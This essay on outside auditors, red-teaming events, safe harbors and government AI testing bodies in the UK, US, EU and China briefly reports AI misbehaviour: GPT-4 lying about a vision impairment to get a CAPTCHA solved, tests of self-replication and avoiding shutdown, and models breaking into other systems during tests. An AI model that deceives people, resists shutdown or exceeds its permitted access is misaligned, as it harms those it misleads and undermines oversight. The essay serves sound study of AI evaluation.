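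These cases make outside audits look somewhat better than they are, because people tend to forget the ones that found nothing or got something wrong. Raji and colleagues admit that their evidence from other industries is selective too, but they cite more than famous successes. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Studies of car inspections found that owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones.

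They conclude from such evidence that outsiders need institutional support. They want a national system for reporting harms caused by algorithms, so that auditors know where to look. They also want a board to vet auditors, set standards for them and arrange their access to companies' systems. Auditors would file their results in a register, and the public or vetted applicants could read summaries.

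Unlike Hadfield and Clark, Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a state license. They found mixed evidence that licensing improves quality in occupations such as accounting, dentistry and teaching, and substantial evidence that it reduces the number of practitioners. They would also let public interest groups, law firms and journalists qualify, because academics may prefer new questions to ones that matter to the people affected. That worry is sensible, but testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires specialists whom few newsrooms or law firms employ.

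### What auditors said in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues divide auditors by their relationship with the company. First-party auditors are its own staff, second-party auditors are contractors, and third-party auditors have no contract with it. Developers hire and pay the independent verification organizations in California's law, so these would be second-party auditors under this definition, even though the state has checked their independence.

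The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organizations whose work involved auditing algorithms. They interviewed ten leading figures, then surveyed contacts at all 189 organizations. They received 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Most of the others were researchers or advocates.

| Topic | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The law should require audits | All respondents | 95% (53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all systems) |
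| The law should require disclosure of results | All respondents | 82%, divided over how much detail |
| A company did not make a change the auditor recommended | Auditors | 80% |
| No commitment from companies to fix problems by a set time | 43 auditors | 65% |
| No power to require changes before deployment | 43 auditors | 53% |
| Lack of necessary access to data or technical details | Auditors, by type | None of the first-party, 58% of the second-party, 50% of the third-party |

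The 80% figure is the share of auditors who had seen companies pass over their recommendations, not the share of recommendations that companies passed over. The last row is based on only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, but it does suggest that a contract doesn't guarantee access.

The survey gives some evidence that outsiders are more likely to publish their audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods or results. Only seven linked to any documentation and four to results, and several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing. Third-party auditors generally did not report this obstacle, and half of them said they always disclose. When respondents named the best auditors in the field, everyone mentioned more than once had published at least one audit. This last finding is partly circular, because Buolamwini and Raji, two of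 the three researchers who ran the survey, were among those named.

The survey gives much weaker support to the claim that auditors represent people who are harmed. Only 19 of 46 auditors considered it critical to involve those most at risk, and only two could point to documentation that they had done so. These figures cover auditors of every kind, so outsiders may do better than average, but the claim depends on cases like *Gender Shades*.

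Seventy-five respondents ranked formal accreditation last among 13 possible priorities for regulators. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend considering it because many auditors worried about careless peers, but warn that it could exclude journalists, independent researchers and community groups. California's register of auditors probably won't exclude them, because it covers audits of a company's internal controls, which people testing a chatbot from outside cannot see.

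The sample was also narrow. Ninety of the respondents were in the United States, three were regulators, and one auditor replied from each of Africa, Asia and South America.

### Do audits help the companies they examine?

In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, objected to making audits the center of policy. An audit makes a company inspect and document its product but forbids nothing, so a rich company can treat it as a cost of doing business. Where the law has not defined harm, whoever controls the audit can choose harms that make the audit easy to pass. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires large platforms to undergo audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", and Deloitte proposed filling in the details with its own methods. Microsoft, Google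 and Salesforce had begun publishing their own audit tools. AI Now feared that passing an audit would make a product look legitimate and take attention away from stricter remedies, such as prohibitions.

AI Now's objection applies to independent researchers too. If lawmakers count on researchers and affected communities to find harms, the work falls on those with the least money, while the companies decide who counts as a researcher and may demand to see papers before publication. Companies can also use an outsider's reputation to promote themselves. Raji and colleagues note that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, boasted of perfect accuracy under an American Civil Liberties Union method while it faced legal action over how it had collected its photographs.

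People worried about human extinction now make a similar objection. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a forum post by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies and that evaluation groups are less independent of those companies than they claim.

Defenders of audits concede a good deal of this. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) welcomes audits as a flexible way for companies and the state to share the work of regulation, though its title also warns of audit-washing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are a vital part of any system for enforcing the EU's AI Act. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), auditing is here to stay, but its form is still unsettled, and traditional auditing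 firms and investors have a large influence on it. If so, critics who refuse to take part will leave those firms and investors to decide how audits are designed.

The record of outside audits is a better reply to AI Now. Raji and colleagues list congressional hearings, successful lawsuits, moratoriums and product recalls that followed outsiders' work. These are much closer to the remedies AI Now wants than to a rubber stamp. AI Now itself credits ProPublica and *Gender Shades* with spurring public campaigns, and it asks for money and legal protection for community research. Its objection is therefore strongest against audits that companies commission, such as the one in the Illinois bill. The complaint about cost remains, because nobody has shown how groups with small budgets could monitor some of the richest companies in the world.

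### Three tests from 2022 and 2023

Outside researchers were already testing language models during these debates. In November 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). Developers had been testing their models on different tasks, which made their scores hard to compare. HELM tested 30 models from a dozen organizations on the same tasks, such as answering questions and summarizing news. It measured accuracy as well as toxicity, fairness, calibration (whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies) and other qualities. The average model had been tested on fewer than a fifth of HELM's core tasks before the study and on 96% of them afterwards. The Stanford group chose the tasks and published the prompts and the models' answers.

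HELM comes closest of the three tests to the ideal of Raji and colleagues, but even its researchers could not test every model freely. They could pay for access to some models, but needed permission from Anthropic and Microsoft to test others that were not on sale. They could not test Google's PaLM, one of the most capable models of the time, because it was closed to outsiders. HELM also mostly measured ordinary performance and common harms, and a developer could later train a model on its public questions, which was Marcus's worry about test material in general.

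Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The team connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. They tried it on parts of the problem, such as planning a phishing attack on a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In one exchange, GPT-4 persuaded an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Overall, the team found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself autonomously.

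ARC's negative result could give only limited reassurance. According to GPT-4's system card, a document in which OpenAI describes the model's tests and risks, ARC could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on the task, as a determined criminal with the weights could. ARC also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better, so its result applied to a weaker model. OpenAI also noted that outsiders who took part in its testing were not endorsing its plans by doing so.

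The third test was open to nearly anyone willing to queue. In May 2023 the White House announced that several developers would submit their models to a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. That August, about 2,200 people tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number or spread false claims about politics. Judges decided which attempts had succeeded.

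The event brought in many people whom no developer would have invited, and they produced more than 17,000 conversations. But the organizers had written the challenges in advance, and participants did not know which company's model they were attacking. A 50-minute session is long enough to find embarrassing answers but probably too short for the sustained work that dangerous misuse would involve. The companies had volunteered and were not obliged to fix what people found.

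### Access, lawsuits and money

Developers still control access. The ARC team, now called METR, has since tested models with access and computing credit from five large developers. Terms vary considerably by company. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that it had commissioned outside tests before release, but it did not name the testers. The deepest access it had given was to a model without safety training or filters, with a limit on queries and a longest access period of more than five weeks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between outside evaluators and developers as lopsided, even as developers promise to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

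Researchers who don't ask for permission risk legal trouble. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, after sending them a legal demand to stop. Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. American researchers have also feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, because companies can argue that breaking a website's terms of service violates the act. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into discrimination by algorithms does not violate it, but one journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the law still "hangs as a specter" over such work.

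Funding is also uncertain, because grants end and universities may depend on the industry for donations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) counts 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. Outside testing appears across developers but is limited, and a small group of funders, including some of the developers, pays for it.

Outside researchers also cannot stop a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says that companies are not obliged to listen even to government testers, who have more standing than academics.

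### A safe harbor for researchers

Lawmakers or companies could reduce the legal risk fairly easily. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith, public-interest researchers who follow the established practice for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to close these researchers' accounts. Red-teamers need both because their work involves making a model produce what its usage policy forbids, which looks just like abuse to the company.

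It is hard to settle who should judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. Researchers have proposed a legal safe harbor and called changing this its most important condition. A promise of protection means little if the company can decide afterwards that a critic acted in bad faith. But companies have reason for concern, because someone who wants help with a weapon can also claim to be doing research. Accreditation of the kind that Raji and colleagues favor would help, since an outside body could vouch for a researcher before the work began.

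In 2026, protection for outside researchers still depends mainly on what each company offers. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks so that they could test generative models for bias and other harms, but in October 2024 the office recommended against it. It reasoned that most of the obstacles they described, such as closed accounts, came from the companies' control of their own platforms and would remain even with an exemption. Newer measures do little for researchers who test models uninvited. California's new laws and the bill that Illinois passed regulate auditors whom developers hire, and the six companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 promised, according to NPR, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

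A safe harbor would let researchers test the public version of a model without fear of reprisal, but it would not give them access to the model's internals, pay for their work or make the developer act on their findings.

### What companies did with the findings

In November 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, the first large count of what happens after outsiders report a problem. Stephen Casper, who wrote it with three others, also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues that calls for more rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies, so he was not neutral on the subject.

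Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They kept the adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could indicate a credible hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own published safety frameworks, so the companies could not easily object that critics had invented the standard. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

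For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. The company had to have publicly documented a measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly tied it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

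The 86% counts cases in which developers gave no response, but some of them may have fixed the problem without saying so. Suppose a university group reports that a chatbot sends voters to invented addresses, and a week later the developer quietly makes it refer such questions to election offices. The study would count this as no response. Several auditors told Costanza-Chock and colleagues in 2022 that company lawyers preferred not to have problems on record, which gives developers a reason to make fixes quietly. Outsiders who test a model before release may also report a flaw privately, and if the developer fixes it in time, it may never appear in a published report.

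The count can also make companies look better than they should. A developer may credit an outside group for a change that its engineers had already planned, and a safeguard it announces may not work. Public evidence is not enough to determine how often either happens. The headline figures also combine academics, nonprofits and government institutes, so they do not show whether companies listen more to a government tester than to a university.

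Casper and his co-authors conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to findings in ways others can attribute and verify. They compare evaluation groups with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. If developers had to state publicly what they changed after each serious finding, or why they changed nothing, the next count could distinguish unannounced repairs from neglect.

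## What is the case for government evaluators?

Unlike outside researchers, a government can, with the necessary legislation, require developers to give testers access and act on their findings. But one of the earliest detailed arguments for government testing did not include such powers.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously, much as they measure inflation. Clark and Hadfield had proposed private regulators two years earlier. Whittlestone and Clark feared that without continuous measurement, new products would keep surprising governments, which would then pass hurried laws. They also predicted that companies would fill the gap by paying for measurements that served their own interests.

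Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to do part of the work themselves. An in-house team would measure what policymakers needed to know, train civil servants to understand the technology, and make government less dependent on contractors. One of their examples was facial recognition. *Gender Shades* examined a few commercial systems once, whereas NIST examined more than a hundred in 2019. *Gender Shades* had used a dataset and methods that NIST developed earlier, so in this case the government helped the outside researchers as well as following them.

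Their proposal was otherwise modest. In a footnote they ruled out privileged access to companies' information, so officials would test only what any customer could buy. Governments would set the aims and keep the core tools, while universities and companies could do much of the work. In most cases, Whittlestone and Clark did not expect officials to decide whether a particular system complied with the law, but officials would help define the measures so that industry could not "mark their own work". Clark's two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because governments choose the goals in both.

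By 2023, the concern had shifted from biased products already on sale to dangerous models that nobody outside the developer had seen. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on October 26, Sunak (2023) announced that the British government would set up an institute to test such models.

### The argument, premise by premise

Sunak said that the only people testing the safety of AI were its developers, who did not always understand what their models could become capable of and were competing to build the best models quickly. He added that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security".

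There is a good case for government evaluators when testing for biological weapons risk, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. To judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon, a tester has to know which steps actually stop attackers, and states keep some of that information classified. Intelligence agencies may also know who is trying to build such weapons. A private laboratory can record that a model answered a question about a pathogen and still misjudge how much the answer matters. But governments are not the only ones who can do this testing. Gryphon Scientific, a private consultancy, tested Anthropic's systems for biological risk. Secret knowledge also matters little when testing for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot inventing a polling place.

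Another argument for government evaluators is that civil servants can get security clearances to read classified material, which most academics and auditors don't have. However, governments can clear contractors too. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed that the US Department of Defense use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models. These centers already have secure facilities and working relationships with the agencies, and they take no money from the developers. The need for clearances is a reason for the state to control some of the testing, but the testers don't have to be government employees.

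A government can legally oblige a developer to hand over a model, which no private tester can do. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities. Without such reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

Sunak chose not to use this power. He said Britain would not rush to regulate because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand, and he was proud that companies had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". On the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view of the technology overly bleak and said it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. A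 government that tests models only with companies' consent cannot cite compulsory access as a reason to use its own evaluators.

Advocates also point out that taxpayers fund a government evaluator, so it loses no fees by giving a harsh verdict. But its independence depends on access more than they tend to admit. If developers provide access voluntarily, they can withdraw it, so a director who hopes to test next year's model has some reason to be tactful about this year's. This incentive resembles an auditor's wish to be reappointed, but it is weaker because nobody's salary depends on it directly. A law requiring developers to provide access would remove most of it.

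The last argument is that governments answer to voters. Sunak said that only nation states have the "power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe. Voters can remove elected politicians who misjudge how much risk to tolerate, but they cannot remove a private auditor or a professor. Hadfield and Clark also hold that elected governments should make this kind of decision.

Voters can hold officials to account only if they learn what the officials found. This premise about accountability conflicts with the one about national security, because the more a test depends on secrets, the less of it the public can see. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration reportedly told the federal testing center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). On August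 3 the White House said it had finalized a framework for testing advanced models, but it had reportedly disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Closed hearings before a legislative committee, like those intelligence agencies face, would help, but the public would then have to trust the committee.

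### Laboratory, regulator, overseer

In 2023 people often spoke of "an agency" without saying what it would do. They could have meant a state laboratory that tests models and advises ministers and developers, a regulator that can block a release or order a product off the market, or an overseer that licenses private auditors and checks their work.

In the polling-place example, a laboratory would send the chatbot its thousand questions and report the number of invented addresses. A regulator would keep the chatbot off the market until that number fell below a limit. An overseer would check whether the licensed auditors had counted properly and suspend those that had not, and might never question the chatbot itself.

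The arguments for government evaluators apply unequally to a laboratory, a regulator and an overseer of private auditors. National security and clearances are reasons to have a laboratory, but the people who know the secrets need not be the ones who grant permission. Legal power and accountability matter most for a regulator, because a decision to keep a product from the public needs a mandate. An overseer needs legal power over the auditors and enough skill to catch a bad one. The need for that skill was the difficulty with regulatory markets.

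Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could do the black-box tests and check developers' governance and security.

If the same office tests models and enforces the rules, developers will probably be less candid with it, and an official who has helped a company repair a model may be reluctant to ban it. The Federation of American Scientists has a related complaint about a 2026 executive order, under which the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, both sets the standard for designating a model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency has the position or the expertise to catch a mistake.

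### Approval before sale

Two proposals from late 2023 called for a regulator. In September Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing in May, published a framework for an American AI law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would need a license from an independent oversight body, which would require them to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. In May Hawley had preferred lawsuits and distrusted the idea of an agency, but the framework included both.

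In December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before sale*, by Merlin Stein (later the lead author of the comparison of public and private auditors) and Connor Dunlop. They modelled their proposal on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and the riskiest medical devices. Marcus had already told the Senate in May that developers should have to make their case as drug makers do. Stein and Dunlop explained more fully how an agency would check that case, through a series of approval gates before sale like the FDA's.

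The analogy is weakest when the agency must decide whether to approve a model. A drug company asks the FDA to approve a drug for a particular disease, and a trial can show whether patients get better. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the British institute has itself said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the score, and no one can think of every way a model might do harm.

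Scholefield and colleagues describe two responses to this problem. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI and biological risk, notes that a model that cannot do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that answering the test questions does not necessarily make a model dangerous. He wants testers to look for evidence strong enough to justify stopping development, such as a randomized trial of whether novices can make a weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who favor an international treaty on AI, would instead require developers to provide affirmative evidence that their models are safe.

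The disagreement is about who should have the burden of proof when a model's risks are poorly understood. If officials have to prove danger, a model they don't understand goes on sale. Requiring developers to prove safety keeps that model off the market, along with perhaps many harmless ones. An FDA-style agency would take this second approach, which Miotti and Wasil favor, and it is more attractive for a risk like engineered pandemics than for chatbots that get addresses wrong.

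Neither proposal became law. Blumenthal and Hawley then introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models, and developers who refused to take part could not deploy them. A year later, testing in the United States was still voluntary.

### What was built

Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023. On November 2 that year, at the end of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the core of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The government gave the institute the mission of preventing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and told it first to set up a way of testing new models, including open-source ones, before launch. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

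AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model, delay its release or make a developer fix it. It gets access through agreements with the companies. Sunak announced the first at the summit, and City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported it as a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. Bracknell News reported then that the agreement was voluntary and that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be needed later, but three years on Parliament had not passed any.

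The American institute followed the same pattern with more interruptions. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. His administration also founded the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. But these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

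President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the duty to report. That June his commerce secretary turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Unusually for a testing laboratory, the center must also guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

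CAISSI cannot compel anyone to take part, but the companies mostly have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models by June 2026, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The center also works in the mixed way that Whittlestone and Clark recommended. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, developed with CAISSI and published in October 2026. Scale used questions with both harmless and harmful uses and kept them out of circulation so that models could not have learned them. It found that models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

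In 2026 the NSA joined CAISI as an American government tester. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director uses a classified set of cyber tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is not enough.

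On June 12, ten days after Trump signed this order, the government stopped a product anyway. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the letter gave no specifics and that it believed officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Its account is one-sided, but a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

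The United States could therefore take a frontier model off the market without having a regulator for frontier models. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The episode supports the case for an approval body for a reason its advocates did not foresee. Without a licensing law, the government may resort to improvised orders, which give developers no published standard to meet and the public no reasons to examine.

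The European Union created a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which gained powers on August 2, 2026 to enforce the AI Act's special duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office first asks a provider for documents and can evaluate the model itself if the reply is insufficient. The Act also lets the office appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request a model's source code.

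*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that providers risk fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, according to its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The office used its powers to request information within weeks, sending its first requests in late August. Some concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients, though many of the requests were about copyright. The requests followed incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. By mid-September the Commission was building secure environments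 in which to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

It is less clear whether European officials can look at a model before release. Stan writes that they can, but the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists therefore doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents, but a Commission representative argued that it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the European market. At the time of that report, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

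| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Laboratory | Laboratory | Regulator |
| How does it get access? | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Formal requests, then its own evaluation |
| Can it penalize a refusal? | No | No | Yes, through fines |
| Can it take a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Do developers need its approval before release? | No | No | No |

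None of the three is the FDA-style body that *Safe before sale* described. The European office comes closest, but a provider can release a model before answering the office's questions.

None of these government evaluators oversees private auditors yet. The draft Great American AI Act would put the American center, which has no power over developers, in charge of licensing private auditors. The draft refers to the center by its earlier name.

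### China's tests before release

China has required state approval since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator. Companies test themselves first, using question sets like those in the 2024 standard that Hadfield and Clark describe, and officials then test the model.

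The Financial Times gave the most detailed account of China's government testing in July 2024, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*. Officials from local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China asked models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance long lists of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. They also reviewed training data and safety procedures. An employee of one company said that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that passing took months.

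The rules state the aims fairly openly. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and may not incite people to subvert state power. The rules also forbid discrimination and protect privacy and intellectual property, so the tests cover more than censorship. Outsiders know mostly about how the tests deal with what a model says to the public. They know much less about whether officials check, as a condition of approval, if a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

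China's system meets several premises of the case for government evaluators. The state can compel access, its testers don't need clients, and it can block a model's release. But the state doesn't answer to voters in competitive elections, and it tests for what its leaders fear. State testing will serve the public only as far as the public can influence what the state tests for, so the case depends heavily on accountability, the premise that secrecy threatens most.

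### Could a state license or audit models competently?

Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere made a thorough objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). The group included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, as well as Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, who led HELM. They examined four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They thought that each might fail to address the harm that prompted it. For example, a licensing office that screens for help with bioweapons would have passed the chatbot that sent voters to Elm Street. They also argued that regulators cannot pursue every desirable goal at once, because some goals conflict.

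Guha and colleagues then asked who in government would enforce the rules, how officials would keep the scope from growing, and what standards they would apply when experts had not agreed on any. The enforcement question is still relevant in the United States, where Executive Order 14409 divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency of the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with NIST and several White House offices, while CAISSI keeps its own agreements. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, described an "unclear mission for government evaluators" in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then officials were also reporting informally to the White House. Legislators can solve this problem, as the European Union did by giving a single office supervision of general-purpose models.

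Governments have mostly used the amount of computation in training to decide which models their rules cover. The European Union puts its strictest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the repealed American reporting rule started at 10²⁶. Such a threshold is easy to apply and leaves out nearly every small company, but officials have to keep changing it because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation.

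Standards are still the hardest part. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that there was no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Testers who check only whether the agent booked the flight will miss any serious mistakes it made along the way.

Defenders can answer that this is a reason to have a state laboratory. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to build their competence by carrying out audits, and the FDA took decades to develop the trials it now relies on. This argument supports a laboratory better than it supports a regulator. Officials who license models before they have reliable tests will either approve nearly everything or reject models for reasons they cannot explain. For now, a power to stop a model after finding clear evidence of danger seems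 easier to defend than a duty to certify that each model is safe.

### Would licensing concentrate the industry?

Kapoor had made a different objection three years earlier with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the cost of building a capable model was falling quickly, so a licensing office could not keep the technology in a few approved hands. Even temporary success would make matters worse, in their view, because a few companies would gain more economic and political power, and products built on the same few models would share the same flaws, so an attack on one might work on many. They preferred to put defenses in the places attackers target, such as email systems and social media.

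The claim about feasibility is only partly right. Training a frontier model still takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and Scholefield and colleagues cite work that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A state can therefore find the leading developers, but it will have much more trouble with foreign developers and those a year or two behind. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. No American license could have prevented that release, and no one can recall the weights once people have copied them. The American center could still tell officials what the model was able to do, and NIST lists the center's assessment of it.

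There is less evidence about concentration, because no Western country has licensed frontier models. China in effect has, and its internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so compulsory approval evidently doesn't reduce an industry to a few companies by itself. But Chinese approval depends mostly on answering prepared questions acceptably, and a license that required months of expert testing for biological and cyber risks would cost much more. Exempting smaller models would protect newcomers only until they grew large enough to compete with the leaders, and Kapoor and Narayanan's argument would apply to them at that point.

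The argument against a regulator that controls who may build or release a model doesn't apply to a laboratory that tests models and publishes what it finds, because the laboratory excludes no one from the market. Bodies like AISI avoid the objection because they have no such control, which also leaves developers free to ignore them.

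## Who has the expertise to test a frontier model?

A state laboratory avoids the main objections to licensing, but it is useful only if it can find people who know how to test the models. In 2023 many people doubted that a government could. Hadfield and Clark, who had described a technical deficit in government, also wrote that new technologies for overseeing AI were "unlikely to be built in the public sector". Eric Schmidt said in May of that year that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Schmidt mostly doubted that government had the right people, while Hadfield and Clark also doubted that it would invent the tools. The British government acted on the expectation that both claims were wrong.

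### Hiring researchers into a ministry

In June 2023, when Ian Hogarth started as chair of the taskforce that later became Britain's AI Safety Institute, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its department was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher had three years of experience and had paused his doctorate to take the job. On September 7 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that in 11 weeks it had built a team with more than 50 years of collective experience. By October 30 Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years.

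Counting collective years of experience can make a team look more expert than it is, because fifty doctoral students with three years each have the same 150 years as ten senior researchers with fifteen each. Headcount is more informative. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it had more than 30 technical researchers, a real team but a small one compared with those of the companies it tests.

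In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the biggest challenge, because salaries had risen sharply and AI companies also offered prestige. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. Some people did join, including Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI and later became the institute's chief technology officer.

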